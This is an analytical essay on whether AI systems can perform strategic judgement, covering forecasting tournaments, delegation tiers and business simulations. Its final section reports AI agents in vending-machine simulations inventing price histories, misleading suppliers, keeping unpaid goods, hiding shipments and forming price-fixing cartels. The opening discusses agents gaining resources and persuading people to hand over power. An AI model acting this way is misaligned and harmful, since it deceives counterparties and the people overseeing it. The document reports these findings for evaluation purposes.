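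The commenter replied that, in that case, keeping people ahead of AI looked like the most obvious way to stay safe. benwr thought this possible in principle but did not rely on it, because AI agents could copy many of the improvements people make to themselves. benwr's exceptions were brain-computer interfaces and "superbabies", meaning genetically enhanced children. benwr's argument applies better to methods than to positions of power. An agent could copy a company's planning software, but it could not copy the company's ownership of a factory or a government's legal authority. People keep those advantages until they give them up, either on their own or because an agent persuades them to.

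Ozzie Gooen, who made the case for AI strategists, raised a different objection, using the example of a small agent on his laptop that met neither of benwr's conditions for safety. He argued that with little money the agent would achieve little, and humanity would not have lost control. He also expected the first strategic agents to have only a limited advantage, because people would be using many other AI tools. benwr answered that the definition concerns action in a particular situation. Under it, an agent on a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and an agent sealed inside a simulated world has no strategic power. Gooen still doubted that even the best human groups are very powerful without large resources, but he agreed that a system with superior strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

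benwr's answer makes the main claim safer but less informative. If an agent counts only when it can outcompete the strongest human groups in the real world, it is dangerous almost by definition. A forecaster also cannot tell from the model alone whether it has reached the threshold, because the same model could be harmless in a sealed test and dangerous once a company gives it staff and a budget. Still, a lack of money would not contain an agent with all three components for long, since one of them is the ability to acquire resources. Trials of AI-run businesses are an early test of that ability.

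### When organisations let a system decide

The easiest way for a system to get resources is for people to hand them over. *Can AI Do Strategy?* uses a four-tier "delegation ladder" to describe how this might happen. The tiers follow a strategist's career from analyst to chief executive.

| Tier | Human equivalent | What the system does | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | Scans markets, summarises rivals' moves, drafts analyses | People make every decision |
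| 2. Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes options and scenarios within limits that people set | People decide after hearing the advice |
| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions, such as price changes, under explicit rules | Audits and escalation rules say who answers for what |
| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or carries out acquisitions, market entries and changes of business model | The organisation needs detailed rules on authority and liability |

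The tiers rank systems by what they are permitted to do rather than by intelligence, so one model could work at all four. The essay argues that organisations that delegate rationally want a track record on a score they accept, whether or not the system reasons about cause and effect. In algorithmic trading, competition quickly moved decisions to machines once a verified measure showed they performed better. Strategy is harder to score, so the essay predicts that AI will take over strategic decisions first where performance is easiest to measure, even if other decisions require less reasoning.

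It names four conditions that determine how far delegation goes: frequent and credible feedback, a limited or reversible downside, an objective that someone can specify, and clear accountability. Suppose the hospital-bed firm is considering buying a rental company for €8 million and asks whether its AI system should decide.

The firm makes a purchase like this perhaps once a decade, and it would need several years to see whether the purchase had paid off. The system therefore cannot build a track record on such decisions.

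The potential loss is large. If the firm later had to sell the rental company for €5 million, it would lose €3 million and the time its managers had spent on the merger.

The objective is hard to specify. If the board tells the system to maximise profit over five years, the system could delay replacing worn-out beds, which would raise profits in the fifth year and leave a large bill for the sixth. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The board could add a rule about the age of the beds, but it could not add rules for problems that nobody had thought of.

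Accountability looks easier to arrange, because the firm could record the system's analysis and name a director to answer for its decisions. But a director who has to answer for an €8 million purchase will probably want a veto, which would put the system back at the second tier, where its decisions need approval.

Setting discounts on rented beds is a much better candidate. Suppose the firm rents out 2,000 beds at €150 a month and lets the system offer discounts of up to 10%. The system would make many small decisions and learn within weeks which offers hospitals accepted. If it gave every customer the full discount for no benefit, the firm would lose €30,000 a month until someone stopped it. The board would still have to watch for hospitals learning to wait for a discount, but it could reasonably put the system on the third tier.

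A board can also redesign a decision to make it easier to delegate. The firm might pay €300,000 for the right to buy the rental company at a fixed price within a year, and use the year to try renting to a few hospitals. The board could let the system decide whether to buy that right, even with no improvement in the model, because the most the firm could lose is the fee and the cost of the trial. But at the end of the year the board would still face the €8 million decision, and a successful trial would not show whether the two companies could work well together.

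For the highest tier, *Can AI Do Strategy?* recommends stress tests and "agent scorecards" so that a board can see a system's biases and appetite for risk before giving it any authority. These would help, but success in a simulated market shows only that the system can perform well under the assumptions built into the simulation.

The ladder is a proposal rather than a finding about how firms behave, and its main evidence is the comparison with trading. It describes when delegation is rational, but a company might hand over decisions because its rivals have or because the system is cheap. Benwr's threshold covers these cases, since an agent with authority is dangerous whether or not anyone had good reason to grant that authority.

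Greater capability can make people less willing to delegate. A post on the AI Impacts blog gives the example of a client who might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system because only the human can be trusted to be incapable of hacking the accounts. A company might also prefer a weaker negotiating system that it understands to a stronger one that could mislead the company's board. In such cases, better judgement would move a system closer to the capability threshold but further from the trust threshold.

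Delegation could also cause problems even when every system performs well on its own measure. In the same special issue of *Strategy Science*, Neshenko and Ryall model competition among AI systems that learn from feedback and look only a limited distance ahead. In their model, the systems can settle into stable patterns in which innovation stops. The editors add that people may lose the incentive to innovate if AI becomes good enough at exploiting existing business models. The model's result is theoretical, but it is a reason for a board to examine what its system never tries as well as how its decisions turn out.

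### Whether people with AI set a higher bar

Many organisations will prefer to have AI advise and a person decide. If such teams outperform both people and AI working alone, they would set a higher standard for AI to beat than unaided people do. AI could then surpass unaided strategists long before it made strategists unnecessary.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations. Teams did 0.64 better than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI.

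Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. With only 34 results for creative tasks, the gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Strategic judgement includes both types, so a team might help the hospital-bed firm think of new plans but make it worse at choosing among them.

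Team performance also depended on who was better alone. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and equally accurate AI across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
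| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. More than 95% of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a person, so the harm from wrongly overruling the AI shows clearly in the results. Showing people an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference.

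If this pattern holds for strategy, human partners will help AI until it outperforms them and hinder it afterwards. People using AI would then do worse than AI alone, which makes it less likely that AI tools will keep people ahead of AI agents.

A board should be careful about applying this result, however, because it rarely knows in advance whether its own judgement or the system's is better. An organisation that did both tasks in the table equally often would be right 79.5% of the time if it always used teams, 73% if it always used AI and 68% if it always used people. Even using whichever of people or AI was better at each task would give only 77%. These are two selected examples, but they show why a team can be sensible when nobody knows whether people or AI are better.

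The experiments also differ from strategy in what people know. Anyone judging a photograph of a bird sees the same image as the AI, whereas the hospital-bed firm's head of sales knew something that was not in the system's records. Dividing the work better between people and AI might make use of that knowledge. But only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those three was too uncertain to show that doing so helps. The analysis also ends three months after the release of GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of how people work with the models of 2026.

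A later experiment examined strategic foresight directly. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) asked 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy to pick which of two crowdfunding ventures from 2023 they thought would do better. The ventures sold a water-filter bottle, which succeeded, and a charging and storage device for power sockets, which failed. Participants watched a pitch video for each venture and listed its strengths and weaknesses before choosing. Some could consult a chatbot based on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes to assess each venture.

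The chatbot broadened people's thinking. Without a time limit, those who used it covered an average of 9.4 categories, such as costs, rivals and funding, across the two ventures, compared with 4.1 for those who worked alone. But they made fewer points in each category, felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of the analysis.

Using a chatbot did not clearly improve predictions. Without a time limit, 66% of chatbot users picked the successful venture, against 62% of the others. Under time pressure, the figures were 65% and 54%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Averaged over the two conditions, chatbot users did about 7 percentage points better, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain.

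The experiment is limited in other ways too. It used a single pair of ventures, so a chatbot that happened to favour water bottles would have looked like a good adviser. Kanis and colleagues told the chatbot to use only information from the pitch videos, which kept it from inventing facts but also from drawing on what it knew about similar products. They did not test the chatbot alone, so it is unclear whether its users held it back. The clearest finding is that a longer list of considerations does not by itself produce a better choice.

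### What professional planners hand over

The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. The answers suggest that most were delegating little to AI in 2025. The report uses "strategic foresight" in a broader sense, to mean exploring several plausible futures so that an organisation can prepare for them.

Two-thirds of them used AI in this work by mid-2025. Of those users, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues. Most used it to gather and summarise material, which corresponds to the first tier. A smaller group used it to suggest ideas and challenge their own, which is closer to the second. Very few had built it into the whole process, and even they mainly used it to collect documents, detect signals and draft scenarios for people to use.

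Users valued AI mainly for its speed. When describing its benefits, 39% mentioned saving time and only 7% mentioned better quality or a wider scope. Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. People may come to trust AI by using it, or those who already expected it to be useful may have been more likely to try it.

The survey measures opinions and habits, so it cannot show whether AI improved anyone's plans. The respondents came from professional networks. People whose work AI might replace also have a reason to describe it as a supplement. Their caution also has practical causes that have little to do with model quality. Some public-sector staff work under confidentiality rules and have no guidelines for using AI. Only 53% of public-sector respondents thought they had the relevant skills, compared with 93%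 in the private sector.

Several respondents also feared that leaving more of the analysis to AI would erode the intuition and feel for patterns that their work depends on, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*, a shorter article on the same survey. An organisation might then keep a person in charge as a safeguard while that person becomes steadily worse at knowing when to overrule the system.

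## Whether skill at forecasting amounts to strategic judgement

A person should overrule an AI system only when the person's judgement is better. Prediction is the easiest part of judgement to compare, because predictions can be checked against what happens. If AI already predicts better than people, the next question is how much of strategy consists of prediction. The most direct evidence on business ventures comes from a tournament that Csaszar and colleagues ran in late 2025.

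### The venture tournament

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. They collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open, and published the predictions before anyone knew the results. All the predictions were based on summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, wrote from the campaign pages, leaving out names and the money raised so far.

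Nineteen language models each compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and picked the one they expected to raise more. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by how many of these 870 comparisons they won. The same 870 comparisons were split among 346 people with managerial experience, who judged three pairs each. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software.

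The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted ranking with the real one:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of ventures and *d* is the distance between a venture's predicted place and its actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guesses score 0 on average. Suppose there are five ventures, and a forecaster swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four ventures are one place out, so the score is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Another forecaster puts the best venture last and the other four in the right order. That forecaster has ordered six of the ten pairs correctly but scores 0, because large mistakes count heavily.

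| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The last column divides the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites by the money raised by the five most successful projects.

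Twelve of the 19 models had a higher rank correlation than the best investor. But with only 30 projects, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Gemini and that investor about 6% of the time if the two were equally good (*p* = 0.063). That misses the usual 5% standard, which the gap between Gemini and the managers easily meets (*p* = 0.001). The best investor was also the best of only three, and none of the 346 managers judged enough pairs to show whether any of them were excellent forecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that AI can beat typical practitioners at this task, but much weaker evidence that it can beat the best individuals.

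Csaszar and colleagues' results section gives the investor's share of correctly ordered pairs as 67%, but their discussion gives it as 60% and compares it with the models' 79%. Smelser's University of Michigan press release from May 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, repeats the lower figure as three in five. The 67% is probably correct, because the investor's rank correlation of 0.45 would normally correspond to about 65% of pairs. That would make the models' lead 12 points rather than 19.

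The managers ranked the products poorly overall, but their top five captured a large share of the available value. Two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money. A forecaster who left either of them out of the top five could have captured at most 66% of the available value, so a score above 83% mainly shows that the forecaster included both. The managers did, and none of the three investors did. An investment fund with a few large stakes might reasonably have preferred the managers' ranking to the best investor's, although a measure that depends on two products is an unreliable guide to skill.

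The published list of projects suggests that much of the task was fairly easy. Thirteen of the ventures were physical products and 17 were apps, other software or websites, and the five most successful were all physical. Someone who always picked the physical product over the software, and tossed a coin for the remaining pairs, would have ordered about 69% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but it also gets about 67% right in a second sample of 26 projects that Csaszar and colleagues used to check their results. As in the research on hiring, a crude rule applied consistently did as well as an expert. Gemini beat the rule by ten percentage points, so it must also have distinguished among the physical products or among the software.

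Some leading models did poorly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.35 and 0.34, below the best investor, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small Google model, scored 0.55. Luck explains some of this, as Sonnet rose to 0.51 in the second sample and Gemma fell to 0.38. The strongest results held up better, with GPT-5 scoring 0.69 on its highest reasoning setting and Gemini about 0.65. But no people took part in the second test, so the comparison between AI and people still depends on the original 30 projects.

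### What made some models better, and whether people helped

Csaszar and colleagues tested whether scores on three general benchmarks could explain which models forecast well. MMLU-Pro covers broad knowledge, LiveCodeBench covers programming, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many fields. Only Humanity's Last Exam had a statistically significant link with forecasting success. A model that scored one standard deviation higher on it had a rank correlation about 0.08 higher, or 0.15 higher after allowing for the other two benchmarks. They infer that foresight depends more on combining ideas across fields than on knowing facts or following procedures.

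Nineteen models are too few to support that distinction, especially as five are versions of GPT-5 and three of those are the same model on different reasoning settings. Humanity's Last Exam accounts for 32% of the variation between models, but only about 10% without the GPT-5 family. In the second sample, using the published scores, it accounts for about 60% with or without GPT-5, but the knowledge and programming benchmarks also account for nearly 30% each. A simpler explanation is that generally stronger models forecast better, which supports the view that this part of judgement improves along with other capabilities.

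Adding human judgement did not improve the best model. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, below Gemini's own 0.74. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap" and report no benefit from any pairing of a person with a model, but their full table shows that some pairings did help. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.48 alone and 0.61 when combined with the best investor, who scored 0.45. Combining this investor's ranking with a model's gave a better result than either alone for 12 of the 19 models. This matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found across many tasks, where people improved the results of an AI about as good as they were but worsened those of a much better one. The gains are small for a sample of 30, and a firm would not have known beforehand which investor to use.

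Running one model repeatedly didn't help either. Ten runs of each of four models changed the rank correlation by an average of −0.01, because each model largely repeated its own mistakes. If the errors of separate runs correlate at 0.9, ten runs contain about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. In contrast, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, considers averaging several runs the simplest improvement to its system. Its agents search for evidence, so separate runs may find different facts, whereas every run in the tournament used the same summary.

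### Forecasting world events

Most forecasting contests ask for probabilities and score them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

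ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting tournament records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081; lower scores are better. For a rough sense of scale, a well-calibrated forecaster who was always 89% sure would average about 0.10, and one who was always 91% sure about 0.08. The institute expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

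*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best AI system, made by Cassi AI (*p* = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with *p*-values between 0.14 and 0.16. All of these systems go beyond a single language model answering unaided. Cassi's breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

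The type of question matters for strategy. By design, half of the benchmark's questions are "dataset" questions, generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, where a computer's ability to process past data is a large advantage. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) noted that in April superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. By July, Cassi's system had moved slightly ahead of them.

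But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Later comparisons adjust statistically for the difference in questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to racing against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

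*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem with the market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A program that copied the price would have been competitive with both, so equal scores on these questions are weak evidence of equal judgement.

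In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems compete at the same time, which avoids the outdated comparison. In February Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems at about 31 on a scale where top professionals scored 36, and expected AI to match them in about six months.

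On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, on questions such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and it beat entries from four start-ups with a combined funding of more than $15 million. This suggests that much of the skill comes from the underlying language models, which anyone can use.

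Winning a cup is still easier than beating the best human forecasters. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Entrants also scored more for being close to the right answer for longer, which probably favours a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. However, the forecaster now thinks AI is close to human performance, having doubted this a year earlier.

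### Whether there is much room above good human forecasters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the uncertainty is irreducible, so good human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can know.

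The Brier score shows why such a limit could exist. Suppose the true chance that a regulator approves a merger is 70%. A forecaster who knows this will average 0.21 on similar questions, because three in ten of those mergers will not be approved. A forecaster who says 80% will average 0.22. The ten-point error worsens the score by only 0.01, so it would take more than 300 such questions to distinguish the two forecasters with reasonable confidence. Even a real advantage over the best human forecasters could be hard to detect and make little difference to any one decision.

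The results for world events fit the claim so far. AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench without clearly passing them, and neither has reliably beaten market prices. But the results would look much the same if AI had just reached the human level and were still improving. Some betting results suggest that market prices could be more accurate. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck and selection could account for much of it.

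Past human performance is also a poor guide to where the limit lies. The same article describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The performance of ordinary forecasters was therefore well below the limit.

The claim fits the venture tournament less well. The gap between 0.45 and 0.74 means that the projects' outcomes were much more predictable than the investors' rankings suggested, so a ceiling on prediction in one field may not apply in another. A strategist choosing among products may have much more to gain from better prediction than a diplomat forecasting an election. The result does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they were writing about geopolitics and trained forecasters, and no superforecasters took part in the tournament.

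Even where AI only matches the best human forecasters, it makes their accuracy much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A board could then ask for forecasts on hundreds of minor decisions that would not have justified hiring a team.

### What forecasting leaves out

Forecasters answer questions that someone has already posed. In the venture tournament, entrepreneurs had invented the products, and researchers had paired them, written the criteria and decided that money raised would count as success. Nothing the forecasters did could affect the result. Csaszar and colleagues accept that the test covers evaluation and leaves open whether AI could formulate a strategy. They see AI's most direct use in screening proposals when a fund or company has more than its staff can read.

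Buying a company is a harder case. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study of prediction in acquisitions by Qu, Kumar and Tong as early evidence that AI can help with this kind of screening. But they point out that the result of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer can combine the two businesses. When the hospital-bed firm considers buying the rental company, it needs to predict both whether hospitals will rent and how its own managers would run the company.

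Strategic judgement also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a firm takes a particular step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions and were preparing a better test. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a board. Firms that buy rental companies might do well only because successful firms are the ones that can afford to, so an accurate forecast of their success wouldn't show that the purchase helps.

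AI agents are also weak at interpreting rivals' behaviour. FutureSearch found that leading agents tend to treat an actor's public statements as its settled position, even when they may be negotiating moves. The agents collected facts about politicians accurately but often failed to examine why someone was acting at that moment. If a competitor announced that it would never rent out beds, such a system might treat the announcement as true and overlook that it could be meant to keep the hospital-bed firm out of the market. The finding comes from a vendor's review of forecasting agents, which does not show that people would do better on the same questions.

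Telling the Future offers a reason AI might forecast well without having good judgement. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on past cases. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. Such research is also an advantage in strategy, but it helps least when there are few past cases or the important facts are not written down.

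The value of a forecast also depends on which options are available. Suppose a firm's possible plans vary in value along a bell curve, and a forecaster's estimates correlate with the plans' true values at 0.74. On average, the best of three random plans is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. A forecaster who picks the most promising of three plans therefore gains 0.74 × 0.85, or 0.63 standard deviations. A much weaker forecaster, with a correlation of 0.45, gains 0.69 by picking from ten. On these assumptions, a board that keeps its best investor and thinks of seven more plans of the same quality does slightly better than one that replaces the investor with Gemini and still has only three plans.

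AI can also propose plans, and a system that did both tasks well would benefit from each. With a hundred plans to choose from, the forecaster at 0.74 would gain about 1.9 standard deviations. But this assumes that forecasts are as accurate for newly invented plans as for ventures that entrepreneurs already thought worth launching. The tournament did not test that assumption, and Felin and Holweg would expect a system trained on past data to fail on new plans.

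Developers are starting to claim that AI can pose the questions as well. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. He is describing his own industry's products. Generating a long list of questions about the Polish market for hospital beds is easy, but including the one the firm's head of sales raised, about whether hospitals still want to buy beds at all, would be a harder test.

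## Whether AI can manage decisions that unfold over time

Unlike a forecaster, a manager has to keep making decisions after the first commitment, usually with less money and with results that are hard to interpret. If the hospital-bed firm started renting out beds, it would have to set prices, choose how many beds to buy, and decide after two poor years whether to stop. An AI system could be good at predicting which ventures will succeed and still abandon a good one too early.

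### A battery company over eight years

The most detailed test of this ability is the business simulation that Allen and McDonald gave to 34 language models, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source. In Back Bay Battery, a common business school exercise, the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and the supercapacitor, a newer energy storage technology, brings in the rest.

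Each year the player chooses 14 numbers. For each technology, these are a sales forecast, a price and the research money for five kinds of improvement. Research spending cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a forecast of $170 million allows about $5 million. A higher forecast allows more research but is riskier, because the player is fired if sales fall 50% short in any year. The run also ends early after three loss-making years in a row, or if sales stay more than 20% short for over three years.

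Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old batteries, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of research in the right areas before many customers want them, and then sales can grow very fast. Players usually do best by keeping the old business profitable while funding the new one modestly from early on. Those who ignore supercapacitors can make high profits but finish with a weaker company, and those who invest too much in them too early run out of money.

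Teaching materials for the simulation are public, so Allen and McDonald disguised it. They renamed the company EnergyCo and the supercapacitor the Quantum Storage Cell, and reworded the briefing. When they asked six models how to win the original simulation, four gave answers that matched the teaching materials, but none of the six could give useful advice about EnergyCo. The models probably did not recall the winning plan, although they could still recognise a familiar story about an old technology and a new one.

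The composite score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and supercapacitor revenue in the final year. To avoid counting that last amount twice, Allen and McDonald leave it out of total revenue. They rescale each result so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1, and take the average:

*score* = (*P* + *R* + *E*) / 3, where each term = (result − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

*P* is profit, *R* is revenue and *E* is final-year revenue from the emerging technology. For example, if profits ranged from a loss of $50 million to a gain of $150 million, a run that made $100 million would score 0.75 on profit.

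OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, had the highest average score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of the 249 MBA students, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had scored well below it. But the more advanced models released later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, also scored below the students' average.

This was partly because they favoured the existing business. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made fairly high profits but earned very little from supercapacitors. GPT-5 stopped funding the new technology because of its "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". These models also tended to lose the job earlier, which reduced their total revenue.

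### What the score, the prompt and the simulation may explain

The composite score favours growth over profit. Total revenue and final-year supercapacitor revenue were correlated at 0.76 across the models' runs, so the two measures mostly rewarded the same behaviour. Suppose a cautious model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors, while a bolder one scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the bolder model wins 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counted for 60% and the others for 20% each, the cautious model would win 0.62 to 0.58.

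The models were prompted only for the coming year's decisions and weren't told which of these results mattered. The students had no stated goal either, but their course covered disruptive technologies, so they probably had a good idea of what the exercise was about.

Allen and McDonald then told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the smaller models had done with the original prompt, so misreading the goal is only part of the explanation. The smaller models did much worse with the new instruction because they spent too heavily on supercapacitors, neglected the old batteries and lost the job early. Although the average score was lower, newer models now tended to beat older ones, so the apparent decline during 2025 depends on leaving the goal open.

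The ranking also depends partly on the rules about losing the job. In an easier version without those rules, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, came first, and o3-mini did noticeably worse. According to an endnote in the paper, o3-mini's lead in the main experiment came less from heavy investment in supercapacitors than from conservative prices that reduced the risk of dismissal. In many runs it invested very little in supercapacitors but still finished with about $50 million in revenue from them. o3-mini was good at staying in the job, which is useful but different from backing a new technology at the right time. GPT-5 and o3 kept their bias even in the easier version, earning high profits but little revenue from supercapacitors.

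A single simulation cannot show whether that bias is a general fault. Back Bay Battery rewards well-planned investment in the new technology, so a model that backed every new technology could appear to have good judgement. Researchers would also need a simulation in which the new technology fails, where GPT-5's caution might give the best result.

The human baseline is also modest. The students played once, alone and in their own time, for an hour or two, apparently with no reward for a good score.

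Allen and McDonald have released their code and keep a public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, so other researchers can test newer models. The latest models in the paper date from December 2025, several generations before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may no longer have this weakness.

### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Tests of AI-run vending machines cover 2026 models. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*. In this test, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and its score is the money it has after a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. It must also handle late deliveries and refund requests.

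Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the results in September.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,600 |
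| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,000 |

Each average comes from only five or six runs, and the leaderboard gives Claude Opus 5 a margin of error of about $2,100 either way. The gap between Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 could therefore be chance, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably too large to be chance.

The table has no measured human score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Epoch AI concludes that the best models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. But the estimate describes a strategy rather than a person's actual result, and the simulation's developers may have assumed knowledge that a newcomer would lack.

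The models' typical mistakes have changed. In the original Vending-Bench, which tested models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, even the best had runs that went badly wrong. Steel.dev, a site that tracks tests of AI agents, describes models that misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops, in which they went off on a tangent and rarely recovered. More memory alone would probably not have prevented these failures, because they had no clear connection with how full the model's working memory was, and the models could already store unlimited notes.

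Recent models stay on task for the whole year but often cheat. In the September tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

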